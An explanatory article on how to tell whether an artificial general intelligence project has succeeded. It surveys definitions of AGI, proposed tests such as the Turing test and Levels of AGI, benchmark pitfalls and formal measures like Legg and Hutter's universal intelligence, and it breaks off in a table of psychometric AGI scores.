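# How to tell whether an artificial general intelligence project has succeeded

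## What does it mean for an AGI project to succeed?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an artificial system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Any team that tries will eventually have to decide whether it has succeeded, which means deciding whether the system has the abilities its builders intended. Whether the system is safe or conscious is a separate question.

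Success is easier to judge in most other engineering projects. A bridge contract states the span and the load, and engineers can test the finished bridge by driving lorries onto it and measuring how far the deck sags. A chess program is nearly as easy to judge, because the rules of chess define a win. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could tell without a theory of intelligence that it had done what IBM built it to do.

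A team trying to build a general system has no specification to check it against, so it must first define success. A general system should cope with tasks that nobody listed in advance, which means a list of tasks cannot be the whole specification. A team that writes such a list anyway may end up building a machine for those tasks rather than a general one.

This leaves three questions: what the success criterion is (the stated condition for having reached the project's goal), whether the system meets it, and whether the available tests would show that. For the bridge, one contract and an afternoon of measurement more or less settle all three. For AGI, people can agree on one answer and disagree on another, and they often argue about one question while believing they are arguing about another. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Jensen Huang, who heads the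 chip maker Nvidia, named no definition or test when he said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind takes AGI to mean the full cognitive range of the human brain and expects it in two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The two men may be using different criteria, so they need not disagree about what any existing machine can do.

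### Where the term comes from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for machines that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", learn general knowledge and reason with it, and replace human intelligence in nearly any part of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or a factory, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle. The machines did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious, and they needed only the competence their work required.

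The name arose again, independently, a few years later. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* dates this to "2002 or so", while *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates it to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

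The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when its makers created it. A project that built software able to run every mine, factory and air force on Earth, but with no understanding of itself, would have succeeded by Gubrud's definition but not by the book's.

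The goal of AGI is older than the name. Early AI researchers wanted to build machines comparable to the human mind as a whole, and several large projects took up that aim, including the General Problem Solver, Japan's Fifth-Generation Computer Systems and the American Strategic Computing Program. According to Wang's 2019 paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, none reached its declared goal, and the field turned instead to practical problems and single mental functions. The resulting systems are now called narrow AI, and IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes them as showing intelligence "only within their specific domains". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that the term "AGI" caught on among researchers who wanted to return to the original goal after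 projects such as Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everybody else. She thinks the division is arbitrary and notes that much of the "narrow" work, including game-playing, later helped advance machine intelligence.

The evidence a builder needs depends on how deeply general and special-purpose systems differ. If a general system is just many special-purpose systems combined, a team can demonstrate success one domain at a time until it reaches an agreed number. Wang reports that many AGI researchers instead hold that the two differ in kind, in which case a system could succeed in many domains without being general. On either view, "general" cannot mean unlimited. Goertzel concedes that every real system will be better at some problems than at others, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik, in an interview with Scientific American, denied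 that general intelligence exists at all, in machines or in people. A criterion for success therefore has to state how much generality is enough.

### Five aims that call for different evidence

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who works on a general-purpose reasoning system called NARS, explains how people who all say they are building AI can have different goals. He distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets the objective of a research project. In his view, a project always has a working definition, even if nobody wrote it down, because its design and evaluation reveal one. If its design decisions rest on incompatible definitions, the project has a problem that no technical fix will solve.

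Wang describes any agent by the sequences of its percepts P, internal states S and actions A over a period of time. Calling a computer C intelligent means saying that it resembles a human H in some way, and he identifies five possible ways.

The most demanding standard is brain-like structure, which requires all three sequences to match: P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H and A_C ≈ A_H. Projects that simulate the brain have this aim, and their evidence is how closely the simulated states follow those of real neural tissue. A program that wrote superb essays but didn't work like a brain would count as a failure. Wang objects that this confuses intelligence with the brain's way of producing it, as if flying meant flying as a bird does. Wang (2022) also notes in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that the standard is hard to apply, because each brain model resembles the brain in different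 ways and researchers have not agreed on which ways are necessary.

Without the condition on internal states, the aim is human-like behaviour, P_C ≈ P_H and A_C ≈ A_H. The famous example is Alan Turing's imitation game, where the evidence of success is a set of conversations and the verdicts of judges who could not tell machine from person. Wang thinks this aim is too narrow because an intelligent extraterrestrial would presumably fail. Turing himself offered the game as a sufficient sign of thinking, not a necessary one.

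Problem-solving capability is an even weaker standard. The machine's actions need to match a person's only at particular moments, when it gives a similar solution to a similar problem. IBM's quiz-playing system Watson and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo became famous for this kind of success, and the evidence for it is that they won. The difficulty is deciding which problems require intelligence. A common answer is those that only the human mind can solve, but then a problem stops counting once a machine solves it, and AI becomes, as an old joke in the field has it, whatever nobody has done yet.

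Researchers who aim at cognitive functions look for the abilities that produce solutions, such as reasoning, learning and planning. In Wang's notation, the system's function f_C, which turns a problem into an answer, should resemble the human function f_H, even if the two are never applied to the same problem. For example, a program that routes containers through a port may be planning even if no person has faced the same routing problems. The evidence of success is a demonstration of each function on a checklist. Wang worries that researchers specify each function in isolation and on incompatible assumptions, so the functions would not combine into a working mind even if every one were demonstrated.

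The last aim is a rational principle, where the resemblance is between F_C and F_H, the functions that map an agent's entire history of experience to its entire history of behaviour. Wang's own definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is of this type. A tester with this aim would watch how a system's behaviour changes with experience and care little about its score on any one day. Sceptics call the search for such a principle "physics envy". Wang admits that most people will stay unconvinced until somebody builds a system based on such a principle and others recognise it as intelligent. A friendly reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight than Wang does, because this is closer to how we judge animals and human experts.

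Achieving one of these aims does not mean achieving the others. Wang gives the example of a perfect brain simulation, which might still not behave like a person because human behaviour also depends on a body and life experience. He accepts that a project may pursue several aims at once, provided that one is primary.

Wang later went further and concluded that no common measurement is meaningful between systems built on very different understandings of intelligence. That seems too strong for a builder's purposes. Two such systems can take the same exam, and a hospital choosing between them may care only about the results. Wang grants that comparing systems on a specific application makes sense, but denies that the result measures intelligence. He also observes that nearly all the schools, probably except brain modelling, end up testing their systems on tasks. People can therefore cite the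 same test result as evidence for several different claims, and much of the difficulty is working out which claim it supports.

### What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose a team wants a system that can diagnose patients as well as a doctor can. The team gives the system a written licensing exam of 200 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 60 per cent, and the system scores 88 per cent.

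The examination is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The 88 per cent is a measure of performance, which is what the system did on that examination under that day's conditions. Capability is what the system can do under suitable conditions. Nobody can observe capability directly, so the team has to infer it from performance. To know whether 88 per cent is good, the team also needs a human baseline, the score people got on the same questions.

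The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and sets its limits. A harness with web search changes what a test measures, because the system can look up a drug interaction it does not know. Burnell and colleagues raise this difficulty for tests of memory in general. They still favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, and they want the human participants to have the same tools. They accept the awkward consequence that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The harness can change a score greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning state between requests,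 according to the AGI Society. Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a capability, through a better harness, better prompts or more computation.

Now suppose the team announces that its system can diagnose patients when it cannot. This is a false positive. The exam questions and their answers may have been in the training data, which testers call contamination. The standard precaution is a held-out test, whose tasks neither the builders nor the system have seen. Even if every question was new, the exam may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. Choosing among five printed answers takes a different skill from questioning a frightened patient who leaves out the important symptom. The same exam may work well enough for people, because a person who passes usually has many other relevant abilities. As Mitchell told Scientific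 American, a machine with a given score on a human exam will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do.

A false negative is a conclusion that the system lacks an ability it has. The system could have the medical knowledge and still score 45 because the harness cut off its longer answers, or because the marking program accepted only a letter and the system wrote out the name of the disease.

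Whether a verdict is wrong depends on the claim as well as the score. If a system scores 88 per cent on medical licensing questions, the claim that it can answer such questions may be true while the claim that it can diagnose patients is false. A team that never fixed its criterion for success can move from the first claim to the second without noticing.

Both errors cost a builder money. After a false positive, the team stops work too early and builds its next stage on an ability the system lacks. If it sells the system, customers discover the gap and trust the builder's later claims less, even when they are true. After a false negative, the team may spend a year adding an ability the system already had, or abandon a design that worked. It may also give the system access and tasks suited to a weaker one. False negatives are harder to discover, because a released product has thousands of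 users who will complain, while hardly anyone retests a design the team has dropped.

If the pass mark were raised to 95 per cent, fewer systems that only look competent would pass, but more systems that are competent would fail because they had trouble with the format. To reduce both errors, the team needs better evidence: new questions, a test harness that does not interfere with performance, and tasks closer to what a doctor does with a patient in the room.

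## What finishing lines have been proposed?

Since 1950, researchers, engineers and companies have proposed many criteria for deciding when a machine has reached human-level intelligence. Some involve a single task, such as holding a conversation or making coffee. Others require a machine to do most paid work or reach a certain grade on a scale. Each criterion rests on an assumption about what meeting it would show, and most objections concern that assumption.

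### The Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, both trying to persuade the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing expected the questions to cover almost any field of human endeavour, so a machine would need broad abilities to pass. He also argued that if nobody could tell the two apart, nobody would have grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

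Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game in this three-party form. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego, then repeated the study with 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. In each round, an interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system on a split screen, then chose which one seemed human. The analysis covered 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages. If interrogators had guessed at random, each system would have won about half its games.

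The main contestants were two large language models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each tested with two prompts. The shorter prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied some recent news and other context. The longer one added the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, usually answered in fewer than five words and did not pretend to know much about the world. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. LLaMa won 56 per cent with it and 38 per cent without it.

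A score near 50 per cent could also mean that the interrogators were not paying attention. To check this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA won only 23 per cent of its games, so interrogators could tell at least some machines from people. Inattention also cannot explain why GPT-4.5 with the persona did significantly better than chance in both groups. GPT-4.5 with the persona therefore seems to have passed, at least in five-minute conversations with ordinary people. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer games, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might make the test harder.

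A smaller experiment in Finland points to the same conclusion. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges in 36 games identified the witness correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times, although the researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, the experiment could have missed a moderate ability to spot the machine.

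Passing is weak evidence of general intelligence, however, and some of the best reasons to think so come from the San Diego experiment itself. GPT-4o, a large language model given the shorter prompt, won 21 per cent of its games, no better than ELIZA, so win rates were a poor measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right, so a machine could improve its chances by hiding what it knew.

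Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly. They do not accept that simple tricks explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem more human than a real person in every game it won. This defence is limited, because if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine with a carefully chosen style can beat a real person who has given no thought to theirs.

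### Coffee and a college degree

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a practical test in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The assumption is that kitchens vary too much for anyone to program the robot for each one, so it would need something like common sense.

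The test requires a body, so a system that could plan the whole job might fail because its gripper dropped the mug. "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that physical skill adds to a system's generality but should not be a condition of AGI. A robot could also pass the test without being general, if a company trained it in thousands of kitchens and it worked well only there.

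Ben Goertzel's robot college student test requires a robot to enrol at a human university, attend classes in the same way as the other students and earn a degree. It takes much longer than the coffee test and tests breadth better, because the robot has to cope with several years of lectures, essays, laboratory work and group projects. It is also meant to test learning, on the assumption that a student learns the material during the degree rather than knowing it beforehand.

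That assumption may be false for a machine. A language model may have processed the textbooks and many old examination papers before the first lecture, so it could earn good marks without learning anything at university. Examiners would have to find out what it knew on arrival, which they seldom do with human students. The choice of degree also matters, because mathematics and nursing make very different demands. Waiting for graduation would also take too long for a project that needs a verdict this year.

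McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, raises three practical objections to pass-or-fail tests for artificial general intelligence: they don't measure partial progress, they rely on the opinions of human judges, and their rules are usually too vague for another team to repeat the test exactly.

### Why narrow systems passed the tests

Chess once seemed to require general intelligence. Deep Blue beat Kasparov, but Adams, Arel and colleagues (2011) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that its builders could not apply its skill to another kind of problem without substantial reprogramming. They make the same criticism of Watson, which defeated two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but wrongly answered a question about Chicago's airports that any frequent flier could have answered. To use Watson's technology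 in healthcare, engineers would have had to reprogram much of it and have people score the relevant data. Adams and colleagues compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time they face a new sort of task.

It was reasonable to expect a machine that played chess well to have wider abilities, because people who play well usually do. But as with the medical licensing exam, a machine can reach the same skill in a different way. Chess has fixed rules, a board that both players can see and an unambiguous result, and Deep Blue's builders exploited all three by having it search enormous numbers of positions. That work was of little use for tasks such as calming an angry customer.

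A single-task criterion depends on the claim that only a general system could do the task. Nobody knows how to prove such a claim in advance, and one narrow system that does the task would refute it. McPherson expects researchers to "downgrade" some tasks that now seem to need general intelligence. His basic objection is that general intelligence includes adapting to unforeseen circumstances, which a test consisting of a single task known beforehand cannot show.

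Single tasks are more useful for rejecting a claim of AGI than for establishing one. If most people can do a task that the system cannot, and the cause is not just a missing arm or a badly designed interface, the system lacks some ability that people have.

A test can rule out systems built for a single task by requiring several. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five: making sense of a film, doing the same for a novel, cooking in whatever kitchen it is given, producing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and rewriting ordinary-language mathematical proofs in symbols. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough, because a team could combine five specialised systems or train one system on all five tasks.

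### Paid work

Paid work provides a much longer list of tasks, which AI researchers did not choose. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, argued in 2005 that machines with real human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. His employment test measures progress by the percentage of human jobs that machines can perform successfully. McPherson groups it with the pass-or-fail tests and criticises them all for lacking a scale, but the employment test has one because it measures a percentage.

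Another weakness of Nilsson's test is that it could be passed without human-level AI, since thousands of special-purpose machines could together automate most jobs. Nilsson knew this, and he wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could be taught any of those jobs. A tester could not tell from the percentage of jobs automated which kind of progress had occurred, and would also have to record how much engineering each new job required.

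The best-known criterion of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition assumes that work people will pay for is a fair sample of what intelligence can do. Morris and colleagues like its focus on results rather than inner processes, and they accept economic value as a possible measure.

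Morris and colleagues also identify several problems with defining AGI by economic value. Emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may affect the economy only indirectly, through a successful chief executive or a popular film, so the definition may miss part of what people mean by intelligence. It also implies that a system must be deployed before anyone can see its value. A machine that could do a pharmacist's job but couldn't get a licence would contribute nothing to the economy, however good it was. Finally, the definition leaves open whether physical work such as plumbing counts. Plumbing is economically valuable, but OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which Morris and colleagues take as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind.

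These gaps make the charter's criterion harder to measure than it sounds. A tester would have to decide which occupations to include, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, and which humans the system must outperform. Comparing the system with the best accountant rather than the average one would make the test much harder to pass.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues tried to replace the single finishing line with a scale. They rate systems on performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches that level of performance). An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Above the Emerging level, they compare systems only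 with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

A system reaches a level of AGI if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It may perform above that level on some tasks. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the closest match to most earlier ideas of AGI. In September 2023, they judged the leading chatbots to be Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging AGI overall.

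Morris and colleagues assume that testers can use human percentiles to put very different tasks on a common scale, and then count the tasks a system passes. They do not say which tasks to count, what proportion a system must pass, or whether some are compulsory. In one place they ask for most tasks, and in another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100 per cent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60 per cent of tasks would be Competent AGI by the first standard but probably not by the second. Their table also has only two columns for generality, narrow and general, so a system that just qualified as general would share a column with one that could do almost anything.

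"Levels of AGI" recommends a benchmark that testers keep extending, because no list of tasks can be complete, but it does not supply one. If a system kept passing as people added new tasks, its remaining failures would at some point be too specialised to matter in practice. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide when that point has come.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind revisited the problem in 2026 and proposed comparing systems with a different group, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they had practised the skill. This change can alter the verdict considerably. Most adults cannot translate Korean, so a mediocre translation system would outperform nearly all of the sample while falling well below the median professional translator. Burnell and colleagues also concluded that existing benchmarks were not sufficient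 to measure cognitive capabilities reliably, with large gaps in areas such as learning, attention and social cognition.

### The Metaculus questions

Forecasters must specify what would count as AGI, because somebody eventually has to decide whose predictions were right. Metaculus, a website where people predict future events, has two well-known questions about AGI, each with a list of conditions.

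For the question about "weakly general" AI, the original wording asks for one system that can do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition;
- score at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
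- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The question about the first general AI system has harder conditions. The system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio, and assemble a complicated model car by following the instructions. It must average at least 90 per cent on a large set of academic questions, with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Both questions require a unified system, so four separate programs behind one interface would not qualify. The system should be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example.

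The assumption is that no narrow but unified system could perform such different tasks. These criteria are more precise than the charter's, but a minor clause can decide the outcome. A model trained on much of the internet has probably processed more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the condition on training data even if it were far better at mathematics than any 17-year-old. A system might also meet every condition but be unable to remember what a colleague told it last month, which would make it a poor employee. Metaculus forecasts predict when a system will satisfy these lists, and they predict AGI only to the extent that the lists define it.

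### One system, several verdicts

The same machines can meet some of these criteria and fail others. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models such as GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2 already were AGI, because they could discuss a wide range of subjects, work in several languages and pick up tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues put the same generation of systems on the lowest level of their general scale, because their answers were too often wrong. In an earlier and easier version of Jones and Bergen's experiment, in which interrogators spoke to only one witness at a time, they judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 could not have passed the test of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

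The disagreement was about where to set the finishing line, not about what the systems could do. Morris and colleagues place the rival criteria on their own scale, with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging and the one in OpenAI's charter three levels higher, at Exceptional.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, developed a procedure called DAF-AGI for comparing definitions. It does not measure machines. The aim is to find out whether a definition would let independent judges settle a claim of AGI. Each definition receives a low, partial or high score on five criteria:

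- operationalizability: whether there is a test whose result competent people could agree on;
- generality: whether success requires breadth across different domains, or transfer to unfamiliar conditions;
- explicitness on autonomy: whether the definition states if the system must set its own goals, or if answering prompts is enough;
- reference standard: whether it specifies whom or what the system must match;
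- procedural stability: whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

Aguilera Briones then tested a common claim from 2023 to 2025, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The table gives the scores for five families of definitions and shows whether the systems would qualify as AGI under each, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

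| What counts as success | Operational | General | Autonomy | Standard | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating people at tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | AGI, if judges accept the choice of tasks |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence on jobs |
| Position on a scale (Levels of AGI) | partial | high | high | partial | partial | not yet AGI |
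| Matching a person's psychometric profile | high | high | partial | high | partial | not yet AGI |
| Learning new tasks efficiently (ARC-AGI) | high | high | partial | high | partial | not yet AGI |

Only the first family could certify the claim, and it has the weakest scores. Aguilera Briones also considers a sixth position, whose supporters reject any single definition of AGI and would refuse to give a verdict. The table covers only the systems in those sources, and newer ones may perform differently. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved about 24 per cent of its private puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly such evidence goes out of date.

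The scores deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people would reach the same results. The first row is especially open to dispute because Aguilera Briones assembled its definition from common arguments, and no single person had proposed it in that form. A definition that fixed its tasks and its human comparison group in advance would score better under the same rules. The conflict between the verdicts is better supported than the scores, since it follows largely from results that other researchers had published.

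DAF-AGI also includes an unscored, descriptive audit of the people behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain or lose from its verdicts, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the wording. An interest in the verdict doesn't make a definition wrong. In auditing OpenAI's charter, Aguilera Briones found that the company wrote the definition and had financial reasons both to announce AGI and to delay announcing it, including a contract with Microsoft. The charter named nobody to certify success and gave outsiders no way to check it, and OpenAI could revise the definition internally without a disclosed procedure.

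## Can general intelligence be reduced to one score?

A numerical definition of general intelligence would be less open to interpretation than the one in OpenAI's charter. If a formula or an agreed set of tests gave every system a score, a team could set its target before building anything, and outsiders could check whether the system had reached it. Some researchers have tried to derive such a score from the mathematics of computation, while others have adapted the tests that psychologists give to people.

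### A formula for intelligence

After surveying some 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To express this mathematically, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. They use rewards to guide the agent towards its goal because a tester cannot assume that every machine understands instructions. Animal trainers use food for the same reason. In chess, for example, a win could bring a reward of 1 and a loss 0.

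The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its "universal intelligence".
- μ is a single environment, such as a game of chess or a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. They may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
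- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string itself will produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each additional bit of complexity halves it.

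There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 would say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. An intelligence test marks 10 as correct, so it rewards people for assuming that the simple rule is right, and the formula rewards agents for the same assumption.

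The formula also separates general systems from narrow ones. Deep Blue would get a high reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue would get little reward in other environments, so its total would be very low.

The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting is a problem for builders because the environments people care about are seldom simple. If one environment takes 100 bits more to describe than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10^30. A faithful simulation of a particular hospital ward would take far more than 100 extra bits, so an agent's work on that ward would make practically no difference to its score.

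### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate this score exactly. To be sure a program is the shortest for some environment, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. Testers can therefore only approximate K.

Even if Legg and Hutter could compute K, an environment's complexity, the result would depend on their choice of computer, because the length of a program depends on the language it uses. They measure K on a "reference machine", which can be any universal Turing machine, an idealised computer able to run every possible program. One machine can simulate another with a translation program, so changing machines increases an environment's complexity by at most the length of the translator. Mathematicians usually ignore this constant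 when they measure the complexity of long strings. But here the complexity is in an exponent, so a translator of just 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin-guessing game and a maze. On one machine, the coin game has a complexity of 1 and the maze a complexity of 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Another machine has a built-in instruction for drawing mazes, which reverses the complexities and therefore the weights.

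| | Reward in coin game | Reward in maze | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent A's first score is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.475. Agent A beats agent B on the first machine and loses on the second, although neither agent's behavior changes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can shift an agent's score across almost the whole scale. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer can run. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the tester uses the same reference machine that AIXI's assumptions are based on. Leike and Hutter then based its assumptions on a different machine, one that gives a large weight to an environment where any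 departure from a prescribed routine ends all further reward. Unless the expected reward from the routine is almost zero, this AIXI follows it, however foolish it is. Its score on an ordinary reference machine can then be arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Testers can also bias the measurement instead of the agent. For any program, even one that does nothing, they can choose a reference machine that puts its score as close to the maximum as they like. Or they can give nearly all the weight to a single environment where the first action decides whether the agent receives full reward forever or none at all. Every possible agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001.

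Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their main proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. The proofs describe the worst case, so two natural machines might still agree about most real systems. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that one attempt to derive a definition mathematically failed. They also report that requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which standard to use. A team that chose its reference machine after seeing how its system performed could raise the system's score without improving the system.

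### Putting the formula into practice

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a test that avoids calculating K. The test generates programs at random, bit by bit, and uses each one as an environment. Each additional bit halves a program's chance of appearing, so simple environments turn up more often. The agent's score, called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over the sample. Programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond are discarded, because the tester can't wait indefinitely to find out whether they would finish.

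Legg and Veness adapted BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, for their reference machine. They compared six kinds of agent, from one that acted at random to MC-AIXI, a runnable approximation of AIXI. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. MC-AIXI came first, but it learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter trials. Small changes to the reference machine made little difference to the results.

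This is encouraging, but Legg and Veness tried only one reference machine, and they acknowledge that no experiment can show that a test of intelligence is correct. They judged the results by whether agents they already believed to be cleverer scored higher. That check works for half a dozen simple learning programs but would be less useful for a system whose intelligence was in dispute.

A comparison with people is a harder check. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used a test based on similar theory to compare 20 students and staff at a university department with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. Each test had seven exercises on small networks of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around each network in a repeating pattern and left rewards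 or penalties behind them. The player had to work out which was which and collect as much reward as possible. The screen showed plain symbols with no obvious meaning so that people wouldn't have an unfair advantage.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where random moves average zero, the people scored 0.237 and Q-learning scored 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. An experiment with 20 people could have missed a modest difference, but university researchers should score far higher than a simple algorithm on a test of general intelligence.

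The researchers had helped Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings and choosing one that suited this type of exercise, but they still thought the main problem was that the test was not general enough. Legg and Veness suspected that the random patterns suited algorithms better than people. A follow-up paper, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012), suggested that the exercises left out much of what people are good at by giving too little importance to social intelligence and to building up knowledge over time. If a company in 2011 had defined success as matching the human average on this test, it could have claimed human-level intelligence with an algorithm already in textbooks.

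### A score from human psychology

Psychologists start with data on people instead of a formula. When many people take many different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists analyze these results with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying variables that could explain many correlations. The variable common to all the tests is called the general factor, or g.

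The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges human abilities in three layers: the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, at the bottom. The theory draws on more than a century of test results, and most of the main individual intelligence tests now follow it.

McPherson proposes a set of tests like these as an alternative to pass-or-fail tests of AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory for this purpose and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its AGI score covers ten domains worth ten points each, and only a score of 100 counts as AGI.

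| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
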